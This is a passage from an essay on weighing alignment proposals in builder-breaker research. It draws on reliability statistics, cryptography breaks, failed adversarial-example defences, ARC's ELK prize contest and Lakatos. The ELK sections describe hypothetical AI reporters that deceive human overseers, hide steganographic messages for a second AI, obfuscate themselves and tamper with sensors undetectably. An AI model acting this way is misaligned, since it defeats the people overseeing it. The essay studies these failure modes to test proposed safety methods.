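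Bayesians and Mayo disagree about proposals that come from a long line of variants. Suppose a builder shows twenty variants to the same breakers, who make five attempts on each, and then presents one that survived. With $d = 0.3$, a flawed variant survives about 17% of the time, so if all twenty are flawed, there is a 97% chance that at least one survives. Mayo would say that survival is weak evidence because the builder's procedure was almost bound to produce a survivor even if every variant was flawed. A Bayesian could reply that the formula already gives each survivor a 76% chance of being flawed, and that the other variants matter only if they are evidence about this one.

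Earlier broken variants are usually evidence about the next one. If the variants share a design, nineteen broken ones are a good reason to raise $f$ for the twentieth. If the builder used the breakers' objections to write the twentieth, $d$ is lower too, because each revision removes only the flaws those breakers can see. Proposals that an AI system has optimised against its reviewers are an extreme case. Both sides therefore have reason to ask how many variants came before.

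### An even chance of lasting as long again

The survival formula counts separate attempts. Littlewood and Strigini considered a program that simply runs for a time $t_0$ without failing, and asked how long it would probably go on. They assumed that failures arrive at random at some unknown constant rate $\lambda$, so that a program with rate $\lambda$ runs for a further time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. To represent someone with no idea what the rate is, they gave every value of $\lambda$ equal weight. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the weight on each value is $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$, and averaging over all of them gives

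$$P(\text{no failure for a further time } t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

If $t$ equals $t_0$, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft has to fail less than once in a billion hours. On this basis, engineers would have to watch the system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before it had even odds of running for another billion.

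By the same calculation, an alignment proposal that has survived three years of steady attention has an even chance of surviving three more. Its chance of surviving another thirty is $3/33$, or about 9%.

The 9% doesn't deserve much weight, because breakers don't work at a constant rate and Littlewood and Strigini themselves call the state of ignorance they assume "rather unrealistic". They also treat every rate as equally likely, which gives zero probability to the program having no faults and so makes eventual failure certain. The survival formula instead assigns a probability of $1-f$ to the proposal being sound. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) returns to this point and distinguishes evidence that software is perfect from evidence that it rarely fails. Under ARC's worst-case rule, the builder needs evidence of the first kind.

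An observer who starts out knowing more has the same problem. Suppose the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours, and the engineers can test for only a thousand. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer can accept the system after it passes the test only if they already believed it had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. Nearly all of the final confidence was there before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini find that a good record with similar products does only a little to justify that earlier confidence, partly because nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

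Much of this has held up. In 2011 they still thought that some systems had requirements beyond anything engineers could demonstrate before use, though they denied having set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. But after enough testing, the main doubt is whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the method for checking that outputs are correct. In the builder-breaker game, the equivalent check is the breakers' own sense of which failure stories are plausible, so more hours of breaking can't make up for poor judgement.

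### Estimating how many flaws are left

Ecologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and later checking how many fish in a second catch are marked. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many faults remain after two people review the same work separately.

If one reviewer finds $n_1$ flaws, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is

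$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose two breakers each look for distinct counterexamples to a family of proposals. One finds 12 and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second breaker found 6 of the first breaker's 12, or half, so the second breaker's 10 are probably about half of all the counterexamples, which makes the total about 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 are left.

This works only if finding a flaw on one list makes it no more likely to be on the other. Breakers who share a background fall far short of that condition. If both start with the same well-known objections, their lists might share 9 counterexamples instead of 6. The estimated total would then be about 13, the number they have already found, and they would conclude that the search is finished.

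Flaws that neither breaker can find are harder to notice, because the overlap between their lists can look normal. Suppose there are really 40 counterexamples, and 20 of them depend on ideas that neither breaker has learned. Each breaker finds 10 of the other 20, with 5 in common. They estimate a total of $10 \times 10 / 5 = 20$, which is correct for the flaws they were able to see. Having found 15 between them, they expect 5 more, but 25 remain. If breakers instead divide the work deliberately, their lists will barely overlap and the estimate will be far too high.

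The method also gives no estimate for an unbroken proposal, because neither list contains any counterexamples to it. It could only help with a family of proposals that breakers have already defeated several times, and only if the breakers work separately and keep going after their first success. Even then, agreement is ambiguous. For instance, many entrants in ARC's contest for ELK proposals arrived at similar strategies, which could mean that there are few good ideas or that the entrants thought alike.

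### The record in cryptography

Cryptographers have attacked each other's proposals in public for decades, so they can count how often an unbroken one later fails. The best data come from a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, to find encryption and signature schemes that could withstand attacks by a quantum computer. NIST posted 69 complete submissions in 2017. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) counted the submissions that researchers had broken by November 2023.

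| Group | Schemes | Known to be broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Still unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Of those 48, selected by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |
| Of those 48, not selected | 20 | 2 (10%) |

Bernstein calls a scheme broken if a known attack defeats its smallest version with less work than finding a key for AES-128, a standard cipher, even if the attack needs too much computation for anyone to run. He counted doubtful cases as unbroken, so the true failure rates could be much higher.

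These figures give a rough idea of how much a year or so of public review catches. Reviewers found 21 of the 33 schemes now known to be broken, or about 64%, in the first round, and that share can only fall as more breaks appear. The submissions came mostly from people who knew the field and had checked their own work, yet nearly half were flawed, including a quarter of those that got through the first round.

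Oddly, the schemes NIST selected did worse than the ones it passed over. Bernstein calculates that if NIST had picked 28 of the 48 at random, there would have been less than a 1% chance of a result this bad. (The calculation treats the breaks as independent, and he warns that they weren't, since one line of attack defeated four related schemes.) Bernstein, who is a critic of NIST's process and helped design some of the candidates, suggests that NIST may have favoured fast schemes over secure ones. He also offers a more innocent explanation, that cryptographers gave more attention to the schemes NIST had selected.

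If so, some of the 18 unselected survivors survived only because nobody examined them. One of the 18 was an encryption scheme called KINDI. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), a consultant's commentary, an AI model has since found an error in KINDI's published security proof and produced a working attack. One case doesn't settle the matter, but it is what you would expect if people had not been looking.

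SIKE had a much longer record. It relied on SIDH, a method for agreeing on secret keys that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. Ten years later, Craig Costello published *The case for SIKE: A decade of the supersingular isogeny problem*. The subtitle refers to the mathematical problem behind the scheme. NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round of its competition on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, Castryck and Decru (2022) reported in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* that they could break SIKE's smallest version in about ten minutes on a single processor core. *The Castryck-Decru Attack on SIDH* (2022), a blog post, advised pausing any deployment but held out hope for a fix. Instead the attacks improved, and Bernstein cites one that recovers a key for a much larger version in 11 seconds.

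Some of the decade of evidence for SIKE was about a different problem. The attack used extra information that people using SIKE send each other, and nobody has shown that the general isogeny problem is easy. Researchers who had failed to solve the general problem hadn't necessarily tested the easier one that SIKE gave to an attacker. There had also been some warning, since *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) lists earlier attacks on versions with unbalanced parameters and on versions that reused keys. A builder who says that people have studied "this kind of method" for years should expect to be asked whether they studied the specific method being proposed.

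By the even-chance formula, a scheme that had lasted ten years by 2021 had about a 9% chance of falling within the next year. One scheme can't test whether that figure was too low, but SIKE shows that a scheme can withstand attacks for a decade and then fall within a month, with no gradual decline to warn people.

Other schemes weaken gradually without being broken. Many of the new standards depend on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve. A 2010 paper proposed lattices of dimension 256 and estimated that breaking them would take about $2^{150}$ operations. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), also by Bernstein, describes how a series of papers each made attacks slightly more efficient, until dimension 256 was far too small and designers moved to much larger dimensions. Papers from October and December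 2025 and February 2026 claim further improvements. The larger schemes have stayed unbroken throughout this period, but calling them unbroken leaves out that their safety margin has been shrinking.

Bernstein wrote that post while arguing against using a lattice standard called ML-KEM without an older scheme as backup. He was answering a claim that no known cryptanalysis exploiting a certain kind of lattice structure did better than generic attacks. He points out that each qualification excludes a class of real failures. "Cryptanalysis" leaves out faulty software, for example, and the comparison with generic attacks leaves out every improvement in generic attacks. By his account, the February 2026 paper contradicts even the claim that remains. A builder can do the same thing by accident. Each time the builder adds a condition to exclude the latest counterexample, "no known counterexample"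 becomes less informative.

By July 2026, the attackers included Anthropic researchers using an AI model. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how they found a serious weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme that had reached the third round of another NIST competition about two months earlier. HAWK's designers confirmed that the attack roughly halves the size of a key step in recovering a usable secret key, and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026). Nobody can yet forge signatures with the full-size versions, but HAWK's safety margin is smaller than its designers had claimed.

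The same researchers improved the best attack on a weakened form of AES-128 that performs 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. The previous best attack dated from 2013. The full cipher, a US standard since 2001, is still safe in practice, and the best known attack on it takes about a quarter of the work of trying every key. Its record is stronger evidence of security than its age alone suggests, because cryptographers keep breaking shortened versions of it. Their tools find weaknesses in something very like AES but fail well before the tenth round. Alignment researchers rarely have such evidence about what their breakers can do.

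The new tools also make old track records harder to interpret, since a scheme that survived years of human effort was tested at a lower $d$ than it would be now. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks this could turn out well, because people will have "real confidence" in the main problems if they withstand stronger public attacks.

ARC's proposals have had much less scrutiny than any of these schemes. Christiano said in 2021 that very few alignment researchers worked the way he recommended. So a year without a counterexample to an ELK strategy reflects far less searching than a year in NIST's competition. Even there, a quarter of the schemes that survived the first round later failed.

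### The record in image classification

Machine learning has its own history of defences that looked good until someone else tested them. From about 2014, researchers worked on protecting image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a network mislabels them. Researchers would propose a defence, attack it themselves, and report that it held.

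In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine such defences that were due to appear that spring at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on an effect that made the usual search for adversarial examples fail even though the examples were still there. The researchers defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially before the conference took place.

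In Mayo's terms, the original tests weren't severe. The defences had disabled the search, so the results would have been just as good whether or not the networks were robust. An ELK proposal could survive for a similar reason if it is too complicated for breakers to work out what training would do.

The natural remedy was for authors to design attacks specifically against their own defence, and by 2020 many did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that Florian Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Madry broke all thirteen of the published defences they examined, even though each defence's authors had tried to do this. The thirteen weren't a random sample, so the result doesn't imply a 100% failure rate for the field. It does show how much $d$ varies between people, because the defences' authors knew what kind of test to run and had every reason to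 run it well before publishing, yet they missed what a few specialists found.

Adversarial training, one of the nine defences from 2018, survived. Developers using it train a network on altered images so that it learns to label them correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not overturn its claims, but these were modest. On a standard set of small photographs, the network still labelled about 47% of images correctly under attack. By 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had raised that to about 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Accuracy on unaltered versions of the same photographs is close to 100%.

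Javier Rando and colleagues, who include some of the field's leading attackers, wrote in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that a decade of work had brought slow progress even on toy problems, and that weak evaluations were often to blame. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break image-classifier defences without human help. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as clean exercises but only 13% of those in researchers' real code. Messy code doesn't make a classifier safer, so the agent's failures on the other 87% were poor evidence that those defences worked. The agents of 2026 are much stronger, and a defence left unbroken then would need to be tested against them before its survival meant much.

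## How hard the counterexample was to find

Breakers have found a counterexample to nearly every ELK proposal, so builders can rarely point to one that has survived for long. They can still point out that the latest counterexample took far more work to find than earlier ones. Whether that is a good sign depends on what the work involved.

People who call a counterexample hard may mean any of four things. The breaker may have needed a new idea, or may have had to make an extra, pessimistic assumption about the world, such as that a certain computation takes few resources. The flaw may have been impossible to see until the builder described the proposal in detail. Or the counterexample may defeat one version of the proposal but not closely related ones.

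A new idea for a counterexample is hard to find only the first time, because once it is published, any breaker can try it on the next proposal within minutes. The next counterexample may then look easy even if the proposal is no worse. An assumption about the world, however, stays just as demanding no matter how many people know about it. ARC's early 2022 contest shows all four kinds of difficulty, because it paid people according to what the breaker had to do to defeat their proposals.

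### The list and the prizes

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine features of the world that made ELK hard. An entry had to work in a world with all nine at once, or include an argument that some of them were impossible or contradicted each other. Most of the features are easiest to understand through the kind of proposal they defeat.

| Feature of the hypothetical world | What it defeats |
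|---|---|
| 1. The rule for translating the predictor's concepts into human ones can be as complicated as the breaker likes | Choosing the simplest reporter |
| 2. The human's model of the world is much simpler than the predictor's | Choosing the simplest reporter |
| 3. Each human concept depends on a large part of the predictor's enormous model, so direct translation is slow | Choosing the fastest reporter |
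| 4. Simulating the human's reasoning is quick by comparison | Choosing the fastest reporter |
| 5. The AI can sometimes predict what the human will believe before it knows the truth | Penalising reporters that rely on late steps of the predictor's computation |
| 6. The predictor's model, though huge, has a very short description, as a simulation of simple physical laws would | Choosing the reporter that best helps to compress the predictor |
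| 7. Some plans involve tampering but look innocent to the human | Relying on people to spot suspicious plans |
| 8. After some kinds of tampering, no further action can reveal it | Running experiments afterwards |
| 9. Undetectable tampering may have nothing recognisable in common with detectable tampering | Looking for similarities between the two |

An entry did not qualify if the breaker could defeat it with these nine features alone, but won $5,000 if the breaker had to specify something new about the test case. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal it hadn't considered that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. It offered amounts in between for several other contributions, including promising ideas it already knew and new counterexamples.

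The standard rose as the list of counterexamples grew. ARC gave retroactive prizes of $1,000 to $5,000 to four people who had made proposals before the contest, then added the relevant counterexamples to the list. If ARC posted another counterexample during the contest, later entrants had to deal with that one too, so a proposal that would have qualified in January could fail if submitted in February.

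### What 197 proposals produced

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. ARC gave the prizes to entries it thought handled every counterexample already listed, so about one proposal in six forced the breaker to find a new one.

No entry received $50,000. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and several contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen. But most entries explored approaches that ARC's researchers had already considered, and the researchers had underestimated how similar the entries would be. Judging by the prizes, entries fairly often made the breaker add an assumption, but much more rarely, if ever, made the breaker think of something fundamentally new.

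The 32 prizes provide less evidence than 32 unrelated proposals would, because many of the winning entries are similar. ARC's list of winning entries, grouped by strategy, has 29 items, and 16 of them propose some version of a reporter whose answers are useful to a second AI. The same final counterexample defeats all 16, so together they are evidence about the difficulty of finding a single counterexample.

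The rules made some resemblance between entries likely. Everyone started from the same report and the same nine features, and an entrant could win by getting one step past them. People looking for the simplest way around a known problem will often find the same one, even if many more complicated ways remain untried.

### A reporter that helps another AI

The path to that final counterexample starts with a simpler proposal, in which the builder rewards reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. The reasoning is that if a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera so that the video looks normal, only the direct translator's answers change, not the human simulator's.

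A bad reporter can earn this reward by making things up. It works out which worlds a person would consider possible after watching the video, picks one using the predictor's internal state as a random seed, and describes that world. Its answers vary a lot but needn't match what happened. If simulating a human is much simpler and faster than direct translation, then so is simulating a human with some added randomness. ARC already knew this counterexample, so it gave the best of these entries only an honourable mention.

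Random answers aren't much use, so the builder next rewards the reporter for giving useful information to a second AI. In the most common version, the second AI reads the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers inside its network. In other versions, it predicts future observations or tries to protect the sensors. In principle, someone could work backwards from the random reporter's answers to its seed, but this might take a huge amount of computation. The proposal is therefore most plausible when the second AI has little computing power.

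The breaker replies that the reporter can send the second AI hidden messages, a technique called steganography. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "On the pedestal is the diamond" mean the same thing, so the choice between them can carry one bit of information. When the human doesn't know the answer to a question, the reporter can also reply "yes" or "no" according to a code instead of telling the truth.

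A code like this can carry more information than honest answers would. Suppose, for illustration, that the reporter answers 100 independent yes-or-no questions, and that the true answer to each has a 90% chance of being "yes". An honest "yes" is then hardly a surprise, and the full set of honest answers carries on average

$$-100\,\big(0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1\big) \approx 47 \text{ bits}$$

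Answers chosen to fit a code can carry 100 bits. If the second AI's task is to reconstruct the predictor's activations, coded answers may help it more than true ones.

ARC thinks simple hidden channels like these are essentially always available, so a breaker can use them in any test case without assuming anything more about the world. Entries that failed at this point got at most an honourable mention.

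Many entrants anticipated this. Some removed the choice of wording or allowed only a few possible answers to each question. Others required the answers to be consistent. For example, if the reporter's answer is that a thief came in through the roof, its answers about the roof, the alarm and the thief's rope must fit that story. The reporter can then no longer choose each false answer separately. It has to hide its message in its choice of a whole consistent set of answers, which could take far more computation.

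For the last counterexample, the breaker looks for facts that the consistency rules leave open. Events on the far side of the moon have no bearing on the vault, so the reporter can give whatever answers about them suit its code. The builder can easily prevent this by not asking about the moon. But when tampering is possible, the video also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether anyone is tampering at all, and the reporter could use those instead.

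The Alignment Research Center (ARC) admits that a reporter may have no practical way to encode messages efficiently in its choice of a coherent story. The breaker has to assume that the reporter can. ARC considers that "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world", and it awarded prizes to the entries that forced the breaker to make it.

This seems a sensible place to start paying. Hiding messages in word order may have been a clever idea at the time, but the builder could never rule it out, because language always has more than one way to say the same thing. The last counterexample depends on a claim about computation that could turn out to be false. If someone proved that hiding messages in coherent stories always takes too much computation, the proposal would be viable again, at least until a breaker found another objection.

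### What an extra assumption is worth

Let $F$ be the set of worlds in which a proposal can fail, and let $A$ be the set in which all the breaker's assumptions hold. A valid counterexample shows that the proposal can fail throughout $A$, so

$$P(F) \geq P(A)$$

Each extra assumption makes $A$ smaller, which lowers the minimum probability that the proposal is in a world where it can fail but doesn't set a maximum. A proposal that can fail in almost every world can also fail in some very strange ones. If a breaker happens to think of a strange one first, they will report a hard counterexample even though the proposal is terrible.

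A demanding assumption is therefore encouraging only if breakers have looked for a counterexample with weaker assumptions and something in the proposal stopped them. This is why the whole history of the second-AI proposal is more useful than its last step alone. The breakers tried random answers and simple codes, and a specific part of the proposal blocks each one. An easy counterexample of some other kind could still exist, and the chance of that depends on how well people have searched, as with any unbroken proposal.

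It can also be hard to say how demanding an assumption is. Some entrants wanted to penalise any reporter that was easy to adapt to predict human behaviour, since a human simulator should be good at that. The breaker answered with an obfuscated human simulator, scrambled so that nobody can adapt it to anything else. Computer scientists think it plausible that a very strong form of scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible for any program. ARC gave this as an extreme example and said weaker forms would be enough to defeat these entries.

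One reader objected to the cost. In 2017, scrambling a function that only checks whether 32 inputs are all switched on took 23.5 minutes and produced an 11.6-gigabyte program. ARC replied that the cost grows only by a constant factor. Suppose that simulating the human takes $h$ steps, direct translation takes $t$ steps, and scrambling makes a program $c$ times slower. The scrambled simulator is still faster whenever

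$$c\,h < t$$

The list of features lets the breaker make the gap between $h$ and $t$ as large as needed, so the builder's proposal fails for any fixed value of $c$. The reader accepted that this was enough for a counterexample but still expected that, in practice, another network could learn to read what the reporter was computing. Both positions are reasonable. The breaker's new assumption adds very little, but only because the rules of the game already allowed a much bigger one.

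The same thing happened with a proposal to train a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors, changing the reporter as little as possible each time. The first predictor would be so simple that direct translation was the easiest way to answer questions, and each small change was meant to preserve this. The breaker suggested that a predictor might at some point add an entirely new way of modelling the world. The reporter would then need a new translation for that part, and a human simulator might be simpler.

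A builder could hope that the predictor would learn to translate between its two models, and that the reporter could use this translation. But these test cases already assume that direct translation is more complicated than either model. Given that, Alignment Research Center finds it "easy to further assume" that the predictor would do better to spend its capacity on improving the new model. Judging how much a counterexample assumes therefore requires counting the assumptions kept from earlier rounds as well as the new one.

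### Flaws that appear in the details

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists only one winner, Sam Marks, for requiring the reporter to be continuous. He received $20,000, the largest award listed. Suppose a thief raises a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. In a series of attempts, the screen goes up in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames and the video doesn't show it rising. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event. The direct translator describes them in almost the same way, but the human simulator suddenly changes its answer. So the builder penalises reporters whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little.

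The idea is attractive and hard to attack until someone asks how to measure a small change in the world. The obvious way is to compare the predictor's activations, but this can fail if the predictor represents the world as a list of sentences, because adding the word "not" is a small change to a sentence that can completely change what it describes. The direct translator's answers would then change abruptly, while the human simulator's might be smoother. The builder could ask for a smoother representation, but the world itself isn't always smooth, since a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later. ARC hadn't found any definition of continuity that favoured the direct translator.

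Flaws can show up in numbers in the same way. Before the contest, the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considered asking an AI to design an experiment that would reveal whether someone had tampered with the sensors. But the experiment could itself tamper with them, and the result would look like evidence of earlier tampering. The builder might answer that revealing old tampering should take fewer steps than faking new tampering, so people should worry only when a short experiment finds something.

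But suppose it takes $10N + 100$ steps to tamper with the sensors in a way that takes $N$ steps to undo. If an AI tampers for 200 steps, a 10-step experiment can expose it, as the builder hoped. Faking a problem from scratch requires fresh tampering, which always takes at least 100 steps. If the AI has tampered for more than 1,100 steps, exposing it takes more than 100 steps, so faking a problem can be quicker, and the vault with the most tampering may look the cleanest.

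When a flaw appears only in the details, the time it took to find is a poor measure of the proposal's strength, because researchers may have spent most of that time working out what the proposal was. A long search does suggest that the builder's intuition was attractive enough to mislead people who were trying to resist it, and that researchers should ask the same questions about similar proposals early on.

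### One version or the whole family

A breaker would prefer a counterexample that defeats every proposal of a given type. As a general approach, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) recommends imagining a model that deliberately chooses its outputs to minimise whatever loss the builder proposes. The builder then has to explain why training wouldn't produce such a model, or why the method works even if it does. A breaker can do this immediately, and it defeats a large share of proposals that change only the training data or the way people score answers. ARC told entrants that it would hold such proposals to a higher standard.

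Other families of proposals need several counterexamples. Six of the listed winners tried to limit how much of the predictor the reporter could use. The human simulator needs information about what the camera shows, while the direct translator needs intermediate results about the diamond, so a well-chosen limit might exclude the simulator and allow the translator.

If the reporter can choose which activations to look at, it may sometimes need fewer of them to predict what a person will believe than to find out what is true. The builder can instead fix in advance which activations the reporter sees for each question. But a predictor that keeps a running list of claims might store a given fact anywhere in the list, depending on which facts it inferred first, so no fixed set of activations would be enough for honest answers. The builder can also show each of many reporters a random selection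 of activations and hope that some selections are enough to answer honestly but not to predict what a person will believe. But if predicting beliefs takes far fewer activations, nearly every selection that is enough for honest answers may be enough for that too.

Each of these counterexamples defeats one version. Together they cover the obvious ways of choosing activations, but they don't prove that every way must fail. A breaker who needs a new argument for each version probably doesn't yet know why the family fails. Someone may later find one argument that defeats all the versions, or a version that none of the arguments defeats. Researchers can use the difficulty to see where their understanding is incomplete, but it is only weak evidence that a working version exists.

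It also isn't always clear whether a counterexample is new. The counterexample to reporters that choose their own activations has the same structure as one in the original ELK report, but isn't technically the same. The Alignment Research Center found it "a little bit ambiguous" whether to award a prize to an entry that required this counterexample. In most cases it didn't have to decide, because the entries had other ingredients that took a more complex counterexample to defeat.

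### Three algorithms and their failure stories

Before ELK, Christiano had gone through a longer sequence of his own. In his 2021 post on methodology, he considers three algorithms, each meant to fix the failure of the one before.

The first is training from human feedback, the method behind the SmartVault's AI. Christiano's failure story requires only that the AI understands the world better than the raters do, and that some plans quietly gain enough influence to hack the cameras. He thought this was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain.

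The second, iterated amplification, gives the raters AI assistants that can point out consequences they have missed. A breaker now has to explain why the assistants don't help. In Christiano's story, gradient descent searches a vast number of possible models of the world and finds a very good one. This model can predict events that no camera records, such as what code is running on a computer, and those predictions are too valuable for a competitive developer to give up. But the search took much more computation than the AI can do while answering a question, and its intermediate results are too numerous to store in the network. Nobody can divide the search into pieces for the assistants to check.

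The third is imitative generalization, the search for a model that people can understand. Its failure story is the one about a model made of atoms. Christiano calls this story even more exotic than the others and says he included it partly to show how far he is willing to stretch the word "plausible".

The breaker has to assume more in each story, from the first to the third. This is modest evidence that the algorithms were improving, because each one dealt with the most obvious objection to the one before it. But the later stories are less far-fetched than they can seem. The repaired version of the atoms story assumes only that the model has unfamiliar concepts, which is a much less exotic assumption.

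The Alignment Research Center often tells the extreme version of a story first because it is easier to reason about. In the extreme version of its story about sensors, an army of tiny machines replaces everything in a room with replicas and can even imitate the sound of a breaking egg. In the milder version, the AI searches for sensors and tampers with any it finds. In another extreme story, an AI commits in advance to its next 50,000 actions, using a device that cuts its power if it changes any of them, so that no slightly different plan would lead to visible tampering. In the milder version, some late actions work only if the AI has prepared for them much earlier.

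It is better to judge a counterexample by the mildest version that still works. A reader who judges these counterexamples by the tiny machines and the self-imposed power cut will think the defeated proposals are stronger than they are.

### When the difficulty comes from the breaker

Some proposals are hard to break because they are too vague. For example, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), suggests using examples without tampering to find the normal reason why the predicted video shows a diamond in the vault, then checking whether the same reason applies to a new case. This may be a promising direction, but a breaker can't do much with it until someone defines a "reason" and explains how to check whether it applies. ARC notes that the outline hides a lot of complexity.

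The contest's rules dealt with vagueness by letting entrants either submit a broad idea with a counterexample that defeated the whole category, or describe a method precisely enough for ARC to see how to implement it.

Other proposals left the crucial step for people to work out later. One person suggested training many reporters and having people inspect them to find the honest one. ARC replied that it would basically declare victory if a person could look at two reporters and tell which was the direct translator, but the proposal didn't say how they would tell. The breaker's counterexample is a world in which nobody thinks of anything clever, so people have to use existing methods, which all have counterexamples already. ARC gave much the same answer to a suggestion that developers reward networks for being easy for "digital neuroscientists" to understand.

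This rule is fair, because otherwise any builder could win by promising that somebody will work out the details. But the counterexample takes no effort to produce and doesn't show whether the clever idea exists, so it is more accurate to call such a proposal unfinished than broken.

A counterexample may be hard to find only because the proposal is complicated. A builder who adds a consistency check, a second AI and a penalty for slow reporters has given the breaker three more things to defeat. Each addition might make the method safer, or it might only make the method take longer to analyze. One way to find out is to remove the parts one at a time and see whether an earlier counterexample works again. If it never does, the extra parts were probably only adding to the breaker's workload.

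Breakers also get tired, and in 2022 there were very few of them. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post encouraging people to enter, describes ARC as just Christiano and Mark Xu, and says the contest was mostly a way to find people ARC might hire. ARC's staff had to evaluate 197 proposals and invent new counterexamples where the old ones didn't work. ARC later said that it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and had no doubt made plenty of mistakes that it didn't have time to correct. It also warned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

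The results fit that description but can't confirm it. In the first round, ARC evaluated 30 distinct proposals and gave prizes to eight people. Over the whole contest, it received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes. The success rate may have fallen because the list had grown, because later entries were weaker, or because the judges had become stricter.

One entrant argued after the results that ARC had never found a counterexample to their fifth submission, which had received an honourable mention. Most entries in its group rewarded a reporter for giving useful answers. This one trained a model to generate the predictor's internal state $z$ from a question $Q$ and its answer $A$, and then used Bayes' theorem to find the answer that best explained the state:

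$$P(A \mid Q, z) \propto P(A \mid Q)\,P(z \mid Q, A)$$

The entrant argued that the steganography counterexample shouldn't apply because nothing in the training rewarded hidden messages. After a long exchange, the researcher replying for ARC realised he had been looking at the entrant's second submission and hadn't noticed that the fifth was very similar. He agreed that the approach seemed more promising than those that steganography could defeat. He then sketched a different counterexample, based on the fifth feature in the list, and said he thought it would work but hadn't yet formalised it.

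## Telling a real advance from a patch

A builder who loses a round usually comes back with a proposal repaired to handle the last counterexample. Handling that counterexample is little evidence of progress, because the builder designed the repair to do so. Waiting to see which repairs last doesn't help much either when breakers have defeated nearly all of them. Researchers need a way to tell whether a failed proposal was still an advance.

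The Hungarian-born philosopher Imre Lakatos worked on this problem twice, first for mathematics and then for science.

### The hollow cube

Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, imagines a class discussing polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The class conjectures that $V - E + F = 2$ for every polyhedron, where $V$ is the number of corners, $E$ the number of edges and $F$ the number of faces. A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and $8 - 12 + 6 = 2$.

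The teacher offers a proof. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber, cut out one face, and stretch the rest flat on the blackboard. There is now one face fewer, so the total should be 1. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the total unchanged. Then remove the triangles in a suitable order, which doesn't change the total either, until only one is left. The total for that triangle is $3 - 3 + 1 = 1$.

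A student objects that a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 4. Other awkward solids follow.

| Solid | $V$ | $E$ | $F$ | $V - E + F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Small cube sitting on a larger one | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| Cube with a square hole drilled through it | 16 | 24 | 10 | 2 |

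The class could redefine "polyhedron" so that the hollow cube isn't one. Lakatos calls this monster-barring, and Campbell, in *Grappling with Monsters*, describes it as the most common defence. It can save any conjecture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) points out that this kind of restriction can end in the claim that $V - E + F = 2$ for all polyhedra for which $V - E + F = 2$. Even a milder restriction can exclude solids that fit the formula. Excluding every solid with a hole in it, for example, rules out the drilled cube.

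It is more useful to ask which step of the proof fails. Nobody can stretch a picture frame flat after removing one face, though the proof assumes that this works for any polyhedron. Sometimes a counterexample defeats the conjecture without contradicting any premise that anyone has stated. In that case, as the philosopher Gregory Currie explains, the proof must rely on a hidden premise, and the mathematician has to find it and add it to the theorem as a condition. If $P(x)$ means that $x$ is a polyhedron, $Q(x)$ that the formula holds for it, and $P'(x)$ that $x$ satisfies every premise of the proof, then the first statement below becomes the second:

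$$\forall x\,\big(P(x) \to Q(x)\big) \qquad\qquad \forall x\,\big(P'(x) \to Q(x)\big)$$

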